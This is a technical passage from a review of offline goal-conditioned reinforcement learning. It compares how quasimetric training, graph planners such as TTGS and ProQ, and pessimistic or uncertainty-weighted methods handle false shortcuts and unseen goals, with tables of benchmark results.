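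Ke and colleagues also varied η for the point in the giant maze, with both navigate and stitch data. Without the penalty (η = 0), the method struggled on both, even though it still had the quasimetric network. This makes sense because the triangle inequality only stops distances from being too long, so a network that assigned every pair a distance of zero would satisfy it.

Too strong a penalty also lowered success. The text gives η = 1.0 as an example, but the plotted runs use only 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Ke and colleagues used 0.01 for their main results. In a separate test, removing the quasimetric network greatly reduced success, most of all with stitch data, while removing the two-level policy mattered mainly on long routes.

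Much of a uniform penalty falls on pairs that the agent could connect, and Ke and colleagues suggest finding better ways to choose the penalised pairs. In *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, Yang and Pajarinen (2025) change the training examples instead. They argue that uniform sampling would need an impractically large dataset to cover all combinations and produces many unreachable pairs that make the policy worse. Their method weights the sampling by reachability, so it still needs an estimate of what is reachable. If that estimate mistakes a false shortcut for a reachable goal, the same pair could return to training.

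### Pushing every pair apart

Quasimetric reinforcement learning had used a similar push two years earlier, without bootstrapping. Wang and colleagues train a quasimetric network to make the average distance between random states and goals as large as possible, under one restriction:

maximise E[d(s, g)], subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the length of the shortest chain limits how far apart the objects can get. Each recorded step is a link in a chain. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two states cannot exceed the length of any recorded route between them, so maximising the distance between a connected pair gives exactly the length of the shortest recorded route.

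In the three-state example, the recorded steps limit the distance from s1 to the goal to 2, and the maximisation makes it exactly 2. Nothing limits the distance from s3 to the goal, so it keeps growing. The method is pessimistic in that it treats all states as far apart unless recorded steps connect them. Unlike a far label, it is not designed to lengthen the distances between connected pairs.

Unlimited growth would slow training, so Wang and colleagues weaken the push on distances that are already large. With their settings, the push falls to half its full strength at a distance of 500 and to 0.7% at 1,000. They also adjust the balance between push and restriction automatically during training, so nobody has to choose a value like η by hand.

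Their exact result requires deterministic outcomes, a network that can represent every quasimetric, and enough coverage by the sampled states and goals. They also prove a weaker version for real networks. Suppose the learned distance for each recorded step may exceed the step's length by at most ε, and the network can approximate any quasimetric closely enough. Then the chance that the learned distance for a random pair is more than δ steps below (1 + ε) times the true distance is at most ε/δ times the average true distance. For an average distance of 100 steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 10, that chance is at most 10%.

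That would still allow 100,000 seriously underestimated distances among a million pairs, enough for a planner to exploit. The experiments loosen the restriction by setting ε = 0.25 and limiting only the average squared excess. Even if every step stayed within 0.25, the bound in the same example would be 250%, which guarantees nothing.

False shortcuts can also remain because the network generalises. If it encodes states on opposite sides of a wall almost identically, training may be unable to push them apart without also increasing the learned distance across recorded steps nearby. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error when they suggest that an agent test pairs that look close but have no short recorded path between them.

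The same generalisation is often useful. Wang and colleagues tested quasimetric learning on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, with positions and speeds rounded to a grid of 25,600 states. The data were about 200,000 transitions from random driving. A planner that used only the recorded transitions scored 69 for reaching the top and 76 for nine other goals, on a scale where a planner with complete knowledge scores 100. Quasimetric learning scored 96 and 86. The network must have filled in links that the recordings lacked, and a method that rejected every unrecorded link would have lost that advantage.

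Wang and colleagues also compared their quasimetric learning method with MSG, the ensemble from Ghasemipour and colleagues, in mazes where a point has to reach random goals. On a scale where a hand-written controller scores about 100, MSG averaged 57 with 64 networks and relabelled goals, while quasimetric learning averaged 163 with two networks. This shows that the structure of the distance can help more than many extra networks, though the result may not hold for ensembles in general, because MSG was designed for tasks with a single fixed goal.

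Random outcomes, which made the method fail in the teleport maze, are a more basic problem. If one lucky jump lands next to the goal, the triangle inequality shortens the learned distance to the goal from every state that leads to the jump. Pushing pairs apart more strongly would not help, because the jump that creates the false link is in the recorded data.

Myers and colleagues replace the restriction on single steps with an average over possible outcomes. They start from a contrastive distance and train the distance after an action towards

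−log E[exp(−d(s′, g))] − log γ

where the average covers the states s′ that the action can lead to. Suppose an action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise never does. The target is −log 0.1 − log γ, which for γ = 0.99 corresponds to 230 steps. Quasimetric learning in its original form would put the same goal 1 step away. Myers and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy's distance if the recordings cover all states and actions. The proof therefore leaves open what the method predicts for pairs that the data do not connect.

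## Restricting which hops a planner may trust

A planner can also avoid false shortcuts without any change to training by building long routes from short hops. This assumes that learned distances are more accurate for near pairs than for distant ones.

That is to be expected, because bootstrapping errors add up over long routes and converting values to steps magnifies errors at long range. Policies also complete short hops more reliably. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with an ant in the giant maze, allowing 1.5 times as many steps as an expert needed, and the ant succeeded less often as the goals got farther away.

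Minimising total distance doesn't by itself make a planner favour short hops. If a goal is 200 steps away and the distances obey the triangle inequality, no chain of waypoints has a smaller total than a single 200-step hop. The planner therefore needs an explicit limit or penalty to avoid long hops, even if every distance is correct.

### A fixed limit on hop length

SoRB, the planner from Eysenbach and colleagues, excludes hops longer than a fixed limit. In the simulated houses the limit was 3 steps, close to the range covered best in training, since most training goals were within 4 steps. The agent heads for the first waypoint on the route unless the goal is within the limit and at least as close as that waypoint.

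Setting the distance limit above or below its best value lowered success. If the only hop through a doorway has a predicted distance of 3.1 steps, a limit of 3 removes it and leaves no route to the next room. SoRB then sends the policy straight to the goal, which the planner was meant to avoid. Eysenbach and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to make success less sensitive to the choice of limit.

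### A steep price instead of a ban

Test-Time Graph Search (TTGS), the planner that Opryshko and colleagues add to pretrained policies, allows long hops but makes them very expensive.

The method first draws 4,000 states at random from the dataset, about 0.4% of the total, and predicts the distance for all 16 million ordered pairs. This takes 35 to 100 seconds on one graphics card, and the method reuses the resulting graph for every goal. Choosing the states by clustering instead took more than ten minutes and gave no significant improvement.

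A hop with a predicted distance of x steps costs x if x is below a threshold τ. From τ upward, it costs

x · 1000^(x/τ)

With τ = 24, three 12-step hops have a total weight of 36, while one 36-step hop has a weight of 36 × 1000^1.5, or about 1.14 million. The weight also jumps at the threshold, from just under 24 to 24,000. A single 24-step hop therefore weighs as much as a thousand hops just below the threshold, so the planner uses long hops only where no chain of short ones exists. In that case it tends to keep the longest hop as short as possible. For example, it chooses two 30-step hops, with a total weight of about 337,000, over one 40-step hop, with a weight of 4 million, although the two hops are 20 steps longer.

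Like a cutoff, the weight TTGS gives a hop depends only on the predicted distance, so a false shortcut with a predicted distance of 10 steps still gets a weight of only 10. TTGS therefore relies on the network making few large errors among pairs it predicts to be close together. The small triangle-inequality violations at that range are consistent with this assumption.

After computing a route, TTGS keeps it for the whole episode and chooses a waypoint at every step. If the goal is within a second threshold, T, the policy aims for the goal. Otherwise the method finds the waypoint nearest to the agent, never moving backwards along the route, and picks the farthest waypoint after it that is within T of the agent. If none is within T, it picks the next one. For example, if the coming waypoints are 10, 22, 35, 47 and 58 steps away and T = 48, the policy aims for the one at 47. Always aiming for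 the next waypoint worked less well, especially for the point agent in the giant maze.

### How much the planner adds

Opryshko and colleagues added TTGS to five pretrained methods, with eight training runs each. With hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL) and stitch data, the success rate in the giant maze rose from 0% to 80.9% for the point, from 1.4% to 78.6% for the ant, and from 4.4% to 78.1% for the humanoid. The gains come from the planner, since the networks and policies did not change.

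They also report that TTGS falls back on the original policy without loss when the conditions for planning are poor, but their full results include some exceptions. For quasimetric learning on the medium ant maze with stitch data, the planner lowered the success rate from 62.0% to 40.1%.

Removing the penalty, so that the planner used raw distances, significantly reduced success on stitching tasks. Replacing the penalty with a hard limit at τ had mixed effects, as these success rates for HIQL show:

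| Dataset | Steep price | Hard limit | Episodes with no route under the hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze, navigate | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| Point, giant maze, stitch | 81% | 66% | 25% |
| Ant, giant maze, navigate | 66% | 67% | 11% |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 79% | 2% | 99% |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 27% | 53% | 0% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, navigate | 85% | 57% | 47% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 78% | 14% | 84% |

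The hard limit did worst where it most often left no route. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that noisy values make links between trajectories look shorter than they are, but this would not remove links, because a hard limit removes a link only if its predicted distance is too long. The missing links must therefore be truly long or have distances that the network overestimates. Pessimism in the distances can thus hurt a planner with a hard limit even when it prevents false shortcuts.

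The hard limit's advantage on explore data is probably due to chance. The limit always left a route there, and when a chain of short hops exists, the hard limit and the steep penalty should choose the same one. The standard deviations across runs were also above 30 percentage points. In another test in the same paper, the steep penalty with the same thresholds reached 60% on this dataset.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the restriction to short hops rather than from the learned distances. When Opryshko and colleagues replaced the network's distances with straight-line distances between body positions, measured in average steps, HIQL with TTGS still reached 83% for the point, 60% for the ant and 73% for the humanoid on the giant stitch datasets. Straight-line distances ignore walls, but in these mazes there is usually no wall between positions a few steps apart. Using them requires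 knowing which inputs give the body's position, so this method would not work on camera images.

Increasing the number of waypoints from 125 to 8,000 also raised success from 29% to 81% for the ant and from 10% to 79% for the humanoid. The extra waypoints increased the number of pairs about 4,000-fold, which gave the search many more chances to find a false shortcut. Success kept rising, so false shortcuts below τ were apparently rare or easy to recover from. In SoRB's much smaller houses, by contrast, 100 stored observations worked about as well as 1,000.

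Opryshko and colleagues inspected failed runs and found that the policy usually got stuck or overshot near a waypoint, rather than being given an impossible route. Computing a new route when the agent strayed did not reliably help. For the humanoid in the giant stitch maze, it lowered success from 78% to 33%, a drop they attribute to the agent switching back and forth between routes.

### Choosing the thresholds

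The best thresholds depend on the body. The table gives success rates for HIQL with TTGS in the giant maze with stitch data.

| τ | T | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 52.2% |
| 24 | 24 | 57.2% | 40.9% | 65.5% |
| 24 | 48 | 80.9% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| 24 | 96 | 62.6% | 2.2% | 79.8% |
| 48 | 96 | 52.0% | 1.1% | 76.8% |

With T set to twice τ, the ant's success fell from 78.6% at τ = 12 to 19.0% at τ = 24 and 1.1% at τ = 48, while the humanoid did better with the larger thresholds. The ant's drop has two causes. Allowing longer hops in the route, by raising τ to 24 while keeping T at 24, lowered success to 40.9%. Raising T to 48 and then 96 with the same route-finding rule lowered it further, because the policy was aiming for waypoints that were too far away.

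Opryshko and colleagues recommend choosing τ by looking at the planned routes, since many tiny hops suggest that τ is too low and long gaps suggest that it is too high. For their own results, they also ran promising settings with one trained agent and kept the setting that improved success most. With τ = 24 and T = 48 everywhere, HIQL with TTGS reached 73% for the point, 48% for the ant and 69% for the humanoid on the same three datasets. The table lists only 19.0% for the ant with identical thresholds, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The benchmark also varies start and goal positions between evaluations, which explains part of the difference.

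### The largest-hop ratio

The planner barely improved success on robot-arm tasks. With goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning (GCIQL), success rose from 50% to 52% on the scene with a drawer and window and from 12% to 13% on one button puzzle, and stayed at 4% and 10% on two other tasks. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data. The test goals lie far from most recorded states, and by the value network's estimates, few or no recorded states lie between start and goal.

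They propose detecting such gaps without running the agent, using the largest-hop ratio. This is the longest predicted hop on the planned route, including the hops onto and off the graph, divided by the predicted distance straight from start to goal. For example, if the longest hop is 12 steps and the goal is 200 steps away, the ratio is 0.06. A 60-step hop toward a goal 120 steps away gives a ratio of 0.5, which means the policy must still cover half the distance in one hop.

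For GCIQL, the ratio ranged from 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and from 0.46 to 0.62 on the arm tasks. Opryshko and colleagues suggest a threshold of around 0.4. None of their tasks had a ratio between 0.22 and 0.46, so any threshold in that gap would separate the mazes from the arm tasks equally well.

Even when the ratio is low, the planner helps only if the policy can complete the hops. In the humanoid's giant maze with stitch data, the ratio was 0.112, but success stayed at 0.2% with the planner because GCIQL's policy was unreliable even at short range. HIQL's policy reached 78.1% with TTGS on the same data.

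Errors in the predicted distances also affect the ratio. A false shortcut with a predicted length of 5 steps lowers the ratio and makes the route look well covered. The ratio can therefore be used to detect missing waypoints, but not to confirm that the short hops are real. The evidence that a low ratio is necessary is limited, since it comes from a few arm tasks and one learning method.

### Replacing long-range values with chains of short ones

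TTGS gives the policy waypoints but does not correct the value network's estimates for distant goals. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (Bagatella and Martius, 2023) instead uses the graph to correct those estimates, so the agent can use them directly to choose actions.

They study errors that create traps. A trap is a state that isn't the goal but looks closer to it than every state the agent can reach in one step. An agent that always moves to the closest-looking state gets stuck there. Correct distances create no traps, because if the goal is 10 steps away, some action must be able to lead to a closer state. A trap is deeper if the agent has to take more steps to reach a state that looks closer to the goal than the trap does.

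Shallow traps are local artefacts, and looking further ahead can overcome them. Bagatella and Martius use a learned model of the environment to simulate sequences of actions, usually 15 steps long. The agent then takes the first action of the sequence whose final state has the highest value. With an accurate model and a good search, this can get the agent out of traps less than 15 steps deep.

Deeper traps are global artefacts, such as high values that spread through a wall into a distant corridor. To correct these, the method builds a graph from up to 1,000 recorded states and recomputes long-range values from short hops. The reward is 1 on arrival, so multiplying the values of successive hops adds their distances. For example, 0.99^20 × 0.99^30 = 0.99^50. The corrected value is that of the best path, meaning the one with the largest product. (The published formula takes the minimum, apparently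 a misprint.)

For each state and goal, the method uses the strictest hop limit that still leaves a path, so nobody has to choose one. Suppose one route has hops of 5, 6 and 14 steps and another has hops of 10, 11 and 10. The limit becomes 11, so only the second route remains, although it is 6 steps longer. TTGS with τ = 24 would take the first route, because all its hops are below the threshold. When every route needs a hop longer than τ, the steep penalty TTGS puts on such hops has nearly the same effect as the strictest limit.

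Bagatella and Martius tested this on 200,000 transitions per environment, about two hours of experience at 30 steps a second. An agent had collected the data by seeking out states where several learned models of the environment disagreed. The success rates are averages over nine runs:

| Task | Policy network | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with corrected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large point maze | 14.4% | 30.1% | 70.5% |
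| Pressing buttons in order | 26.7% | 23.2% | 41.0% |
| Pushing an object with an arm | 8.3% | 69.3% | 64.7% |
| Kitchen tasks | 11.0% | 37.9% | 36.5% |

The correction helped on the two tasks with long routes. On the pushing and kitchen tasks, the graph added nothing to the gain from planning ahead. This fits the distinction between local and global artefacts, although the maze test used only three goals.

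Bagatella and Martius also tried SoRB's approach, in which the graph supplies only the next waypoint. It was not effective and sometimes did worse than planning ahead without a graph, partly because very close waypoints made the agent slow down in the maze to avoid overshooting them. TTGS avoids much of this slowdown by aiming for the farthest waypoint within T.

Sampling the graph's states uniformly also hurt success on the long tasks. The agent always started in one corner of the maze, so uniform sampling would pick many states from well-visited areas and few from remote ones. Bagatella and Martius favour states in sparsely visited areas. Opryshko and colleagues sampled uniformly without this problem, but they used data from a different benchmark and four times as many states.

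The correction is slow. The policy network can choose more than 100 actions a second, compared with 3 for planning ahead and 0.3 for planning with corrected values. Bagatella and Martius expect an optimised implementation to be much faster. They also tried to remove the traps by penalising the values of those states during training, but the results depended heavily on the settings and the values often became too pessimistic.

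This method can also accept a hop wrongly estimated as short, because such a hop passes even the strictest limit. The method reduces this risk by using only recorded states as graph nodes and leaving as few alternative paths as possible.

### Keeping learned waypoints inside the data

If waypoints are recorded states, the agent or its predecessor has visited them. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025) instead train only 100 waypoints to cover a maze evenly. A learned waypoint can end up inside a wall, so their method, ProQ, also trains a detector for places outside the data.

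The detector outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that a state resembles the recorded ones. The recordings contain no examples of impossible states, so ProQ makes them up from pairs of recorded states s₁ and s₂:

between the two: (1 − α)·s₁ + α·s₂

beyond the first: (1 + β)·s₁ − β·s₂

where α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1. For positions (2, 3) and (6, 3) and α = β = 0.5, the invented positions are (4, 3) and (0, 3). The first might be inside a wall and the second outside the maze.

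Some invented states will lie in open corridors. To keep the detector from rejecting those places, ProQ raises the weight on recorded states until the detector accepts nearly all recorded states. This weight settled at around 1,000. If invented states are ten times as common as recorded ones at some spot, the best output there is 1,000/(1,000 + 10), or 0.99, so the detector still accepts it. In a wall, where there are no recorded states, the best output is 0.

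ProQ places the waypoints by minimising two terms. The first sums 1/d over all pairs of waypoints, where d is the learned distance, and pushes them apart like electric charges. The second is a penalty of −log ψ for each waypoint, where ψ is the detector's output. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.01 at ψ = 0.99 and 4.6 at ψ = 0.01, so it keeps the waypoints from drifting out of the corridors.

ProQ takes its distances from Wang and colleagues' quasimetric learning, drops hops longer than 100 steps, and finds the shortest routes among the rest. The limit must also apply to the agent's own first hop. Otherwise, because these distances obey the triangle inequality, heading straight for the goal would always look at least as short as any route with several hops. The published pseudocode does not show a limit on that first hop.

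On OGBench's point mazes, ProQ succeeded in 92% of runs in the giant maze with navigate data and 99% with stitch data, compared with 68% and 50% for quasimetric learning alone. In the teleport maze, it succeeded in 43% and 35% of runs, below the best earlier results of 45% and 44%. Kobanda and colleagues report that random jumps disturb the learned distances and the spacing of the waypoints.

Kobanda and colleagues don't report a success rate for ProQ without its detector, so it's unclear how much the detector contributes. When they removed it, many waypoints drifted far outside the giant maze, and they warn that routes through such places would look too short. TTGS has no detector, and with quasimetric learning it reached 88% and 93% on the same two giant-maze datasets, close to ProQ's results. Using recorded states as waypoints seems to make a detector unnecessary, but it requires storing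 and comparing thousands of states instead of 100.

The detector also checks individual states rather than the hops between them, so two waypoints on opposite sides of a wall can both be well inside the data while the learned distance between them is wrong. Only the learned distance and the 100-step limit protect against such a hop.

It is also unclear whether the detector would work beyond point mazes. These were the only environments tested, with three training runs per dataset. A point's state is little more than its position, so mixing two states often gives a position inside a wall. Mixing two states of a simulated ant would often give an impossible posture, and a detector could learn to recognise those postures without learning where the walls are. Kobanda and colleagues prove that the detector separates reachable from unreachable states if the invented states densely cover the region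 around the data. They acknowledge that their mixing does not ensure this and that full coverage becomes exponentially harder with more dimensions.

### Does a planner still need an ensemble?

Opryshko and colleagues argue that ordinary value networks are consistent enough at short range to plan with, and that additions such as specially trained ensembles are often unnecessary. But Eysenbach and colleagues found their ensemble important for planning on images. Both findings can hold because the tests differ in many ways.

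One difference between TTGS and SoRB is the input. Most of the TTGS results use positions and joint angles, so a network can easily tell two rooms apart. SoRB's agent had only small images, in which two distant rooms can look alike.

The training goals differed as well. SoRB's network trained mostly on nearby goals, so it had few examples of distant pairs to learn from. The implicit methods used with TTGS drew 30% of their goals at random from the whole dataset and 50% from later in the same trajectory, about 100 steps ahead on average. Quasimetric learning used only random goals. These methods therefore had many more examples of distant pairs than SoRB did.

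Opryshko and colleagues also tested image-based mazes, with less consistent results. TTGS raised HIQL's success rate with the ant from 29% to 66% in the large stitch maze and from 0.2% to 32% in the giant one. With the humanoid, success stayed below 1% with or without TTGS. Graph-Assisted Stitching, a competing planner that trains its own distance representation, reached 77% and 52% on the same two ant datasets. In the giant maze with navigate data, it reached 67%, compared with 8% for HIQL with TTGS. Specialised training therefore still seems worthwhile on images, although Graph-Assisted Stitching's advantage doesn't come from an ensemble.

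The TTGS experiments also don't cleanly compare one network with several. HIQL's distance already averages two value outputs. GCIQL has a single output, and with TTGS it reached 98% with the point in the giant stitch maze but never more than 4% on images. Its policy was almost as poor on images without the planner, so those failures don't show that a single output is too few. Opryshko and colleagues did not test larger ensembles, but they suggest combining several noisy distance estimates to make the edge costs more robust.

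## What caution costs in goals reached

A method that lengthens doubtful distances will also lengthen some correct ones, and the agent may then miss goals it could have reached. In the three-state example, no recorded step leads from s3 to the goal. s3 may be a dead end, or the goal may be one step away through a door that no recorded run used. The recordings are identical in both cases, so a method that learns only from them gives the same distance. Penalizing the distance from s3 to the goal prevents a false shortcut if s3 is a dead end, but hides a real route if the door exists, much as a hop limit does when it removes the only link between two rooms.

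A penalty harms an agent that follows the smallest distance only if it differs enough between routes to change which one looks shortest. Suppose a goal lies 10 steps to the left of an agent, and all the recordings lie to the right. A step to the left leaves 9 steps to go, but the states there are unfamiliar, so the penalty adds 5, for a total of 14. A step to the right leaves 11 steps to go, and the penalty adds only 1, for a total of 12. The agent therefore moves right, away from a goal it could easily reach.

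### Scoring familiar and unseen goals separately

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of how caution affects the goals reached, scoring goals inside and outside the recorded region separately. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues made MSG, the pessimistic ensemble from Ghasemipour and colleagues, more cautious by subtracting 7 standard deviations instead of 5. Success on familiar goals rose from 68.5% to 69.9%, which would have favored the change if only those goals had been tested, but success on unseen goals fell from 43.1% to 39.4%.

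They also mapped success from a fixed start, with a colour for each goal position. On two of their tasks, conservative Q-learning reached only goals within the recorded region. Unweighted imitation with relabelled goals missed some goals even there.

Later work seldom separates seen goals from unseen ones. *Dual Advantage Fields* lists generalisation to unseen goals among the abilities that OGBench tests, but reports the benchmark's usual average over all goals. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) defines the aim as reaching any goal encountered in the dataset, which excludes unseen goals.

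### Half a circle of recordings

Yang and colleagues began with a point that moves on a plane, by up to 1 unit along each axis per step. There are no walls, so every goal is reachable and the best policy is to head straight for it. The recordings lie mostly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, while the test goals lie all around that circle and a second one of radius 20.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods, all of which use relabelled goals except plain imitation. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, has no protection against overestimated values. Conservative Q-learning adds its penalty on unrecorded actions to DDPG. Imitation learning trains a network to output the recorded action for a given state and goal. Weighted imitation does the same but gives more weight to actions that a value network rates highly. WGCSL is an earlier method of this kind, and GOAT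 is the version they propose. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Recordings | Test circle | GOAT | WGCSL | Plain imitation | Conservative Q-learning | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean expert runs | Radius 10 | 86 | 82 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 clean expert runs | Radius 20 | 48 | 40 | 45 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 noisy runs | Radius 10 | 94 | 94 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
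| 10 noisy runs | Radius 20 | 69 | 53 | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 noisy runs | Radius 10 | 100 | 96 | 57 | 84 | 60 |
| 50 noisy runs | Radius 20 | 92 | 81 | 10 | 75 | 16 |

When trained on clean expert data, conservative Q-learning stayed in the upper half, which limited it to at most about half of the goals on the smaller circle. It reached 39% of them. Yang and colleagues varied the penalty's strength 500-fold, but success never rose above 45% on the smaller circle or 9% on the larger one.

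The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because DDPG has no penalty and reached no goals with the same data. The data's coverage mattered more than the penalty. With 50 noisy runs, conservative Q-learning reached 75% of the goals on the larger circle. Weakening the penalty to a hundredth of its strength lowered that to 46%.

### The 26-task benchmark

The main benchmark has nine groups of tasks in which a simulated robot arm reaches, pushes, slides or picks up an object, or a robot hand brings its fingers to a target position. Each group has one task with familiar goals, and another 17 tasks have unseen goals. In one pushing group, for example, the object starts and ends on the right side of the table in every recorded run. In the unseen tasks, it starts on the left, has to end up on the left, or both. In four of the 17, only the start is new, so "unseen goals" means unseen combinations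 of start and goal.

The datasets contain between 200 and 20,000 trajectories of 50 steps each. Yang and colleagues tested every method on 200 random goals per task, with five training runs. The last column gives the success rate on unseen goals divided by the success rate on familiar goals.

| Method | Type | Familiar goals | Unseen goals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% | 75% |
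| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
| Implicit Q-learning | Weighted imitation | 89.3% | 60.0% | 67% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation, no relabelling | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| Conservative Q-learning | Penalty on unrecorded actions | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| MSG | Penalty on disagreement | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| DDPG | No defence | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| Plain imitation | Copies all recorded actions | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

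Conservative Q-learning, which differs from DDPG only in adding a penalty that makes value estimates pessimistic, succeeded nearly twice as often on unseen goals. So although pessimism can make reachable goals look unreachable, an agent that acts on inflated values reaches even fewer goals.

Weighted imitation did better than pessimistic methods on unfamiliar goals, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to pessimism restraining generalisation. The averages are weak evidence for that explanation, because the pessimistic methods also scored about 20 points below WGCSL, a weighted imitation method, on familiar goals. Conservative Q-learning, one of the pessimistic methods, kept almost the same share of its success as WGCSL did when the goals were unfamiliar.

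Much of the gap on familiar goals comes from the sliding and hand tasks, which the pessimistic methods mostly failed. Without those three groups, success on familiar goals averages 92% for conservative Q-learning, 95% for MSG and 97% for WGCSL. On the 12 remaining unseen tasks, the averages are 64%, 59% and 74%, in the same order. The pessimistic methods still fall further behind WGCSL on unseen goals, though familiar-goal scores this close to 100% could hide larger differences in skill.

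The loss also varies by task. Conservative Q-learning succeeded in 82 to 86% of attempts to pick up objects on the unfamiliar side of the table, compared with 92% on the familiar side. For pushing, its success rate fell from 83% to between 35% and 46%.

Relabelling also affects success on unseen goals. GoFAR, which uses weighted imitation without relabelling, did worse on these goals than conservative Q-learning. When Yang and colleagues added relabelling, GoFAR's success on unseen goals rose by a large margin, but its overall performance did not improve.

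Ke and colleagues penalise unconnected pairs of states and goals, but none of these methods does. The penalty in conservative Q-learning applies to goals in the data and affects unseen goals only through how the network generalises. The benchmark therefore measures how much caution about actions reduces the number of goals reached. A penalty on random pairs might reduce it more or less.

### Giving uncertain pairs more weight

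GOAT trains five value networks and, like MSG, measures how much they disagree. But where MSG lowers the value of an uncertain choice, GOAT makes uncertain pairs count for more in training. Each recorded action a, taken in state s with relabelled goal g, gets the weight

u(s, g) · exp(βA) · ε(A)

where A is the action's advantage over what the value networks predicted.

The two factors that contain A keep the policy cautious about actions. The exponential gives more weight to actions with a high advantage. The factor ε is 1 for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. In most tasks, the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions exceed it, so each of these actions has at least 20 times the weight of any other. The policy still learns only from recorded actions.

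The factor u depends on uncertainty. GOAT rescales the networks' standard deviation to a number x between 0 and 1 and computes

u = min(1, 0.5 + tanh(w·x))

With w = 2, u is 0.5 for the most certain pairs, 0.70 at x = 0.1, and 1 when x is about 0.27 or higher. Uncertainty can therefore double a pair's weight at most.

In most of the tasks, giving more weight to doubtful pairs carries little risk of strengthening a false shortcut, because relabelling takes the goal from later in the same trajectory. The networks may give different distances for such a pair, but the recording shows that the agent can reach the goal. Giving the same weight to a randomly drawn pair would lack this safeguard, since there may be no route between its states.

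When Yang and colleagues ranked 10,000 relabelled examples by u, those with high weights tended to have goals farther from the current state and larger differences between the policy's action and the recorded one. An opposite weighting from earlier work, which favours nearby goals, raised WGCSL's success on familiar goals from 88.1% to 88.4% but lowered its success on unseen goals from 62.1% to 59.5%.

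To see what each part of GOAT contributes, they added the parts one at a time to plain imitation.

| Version | Success on unseen goals | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7% | |
| + relabelled goals | 28.8% | 7.1 |
| + exponential advantage weight | 53.1% | 24.3 |
| + threshold on the advantage | 62.1% | 9.0 |
| + five value networks | 63.4% | 1.3 |
| + uncertainty weight | 67.9% | 4.5 |
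| + expectile regression | 70.9% | 3.0 |

Two thirds of the total gain comes from choosing which recorded actions to copy. The uncertainty weight adds 4.5 points, but Yang and colleagues tuned w separately for each group of tasks and found that the best value varied, so a single setting would probably gain less. Success on unseen goals rose from 64.0% with two networks to 67.9% with five, then fell to 65.3% with seven, while success on familiar goals hardly changed.

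The last row makes it harder to blame pessimism in general. Implicit value learning uses expectile regression to favour good outcomes, but here it favours bad ones. This makes the values more pessimistic, yet success on unseen goals rose. Adding the penalty from conservative Q-learning to WGCSL, however, did not help. Yang and colleagues suspect that the lower expectile ranks the recorded actions more accurately. Since the policy only copies recorded actions, values that are too low do little harm as long as the ranking is right.

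Another design choice, unrelated to caution, mattered far more than the uncertainty weight. GOAT learns a value for each action. When Yang and colleagues had it learn a value for each state instead, as in implicit value learning, success on familiar goals fell only from 90.3% to 87.8%, but success on unseen goals fell from 67.9% to 51.4%.

### What the theory covers

Yang and colleagues derive GOAT's design from a bound on how much worse a policy does than an expert on new pairs of start and goal. With high probability, the expected loss in return is at most

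2R/(1 − γ)² · (imitation error + gap to the expert + distribution shift + sampling error)

where R is the largest reward. The imitation error is the difference between the policy and the weighted recordings it copies, and the gap to the expert is the difference between those recordings and truly expert behaviour. The distribution shift measures how far the test pairs differ from the training pairs, on a scale from 0 to 2. The sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, which is their argument for relabelling.

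The bound is too loose to predict much about how an agent will do on goals that are entirely absent from the data, so it is more useful as a list of quantities to reduce than as a guarantee. With the paper's settings of R = 1 and γ = 0.98, the factor in front is 5,000. If no test pair occurs in training, the shift is 2 and the bound is at least 10,000, although no policy can lose more than 50.

A second theorem supports the uncertainty weight. If nothing is known about the test goals, the worst possible shift is smallest when the training pairs are spread evenly over all possible pairs. Giving rare pairs more weight brings the data closer to an even spread, and disagreement is a rough sign that a pair is rare. But weighting can't make up for pairs that are missing from the data. If every recording is on the right side of the table, GOAT can balance the near and far parts of that side, but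 success on the left still depends on how the policy network generalises.

### Results since 2023

The main qualification to Yang and colleagues' argument comes from Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (July 2026), who argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether it respects the symmetries of the task. In their test, a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits on a circle must bring its hand to the centre. They trained networks with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested them at other angles, where the best possible return is about 1.

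They trained the networks on values that were deliberately too low. When they lowered the values equally at all four positions, the test return was 0.99, even when the values were too low by ten times the maximum return. When they lowered the values unequally, by up to 1, the test return was 0.68, although the return at the training positions was still perfect. At the largest unequal reduction, the test return fell to 0.23, but performance at the training positions had also collapsed by then.

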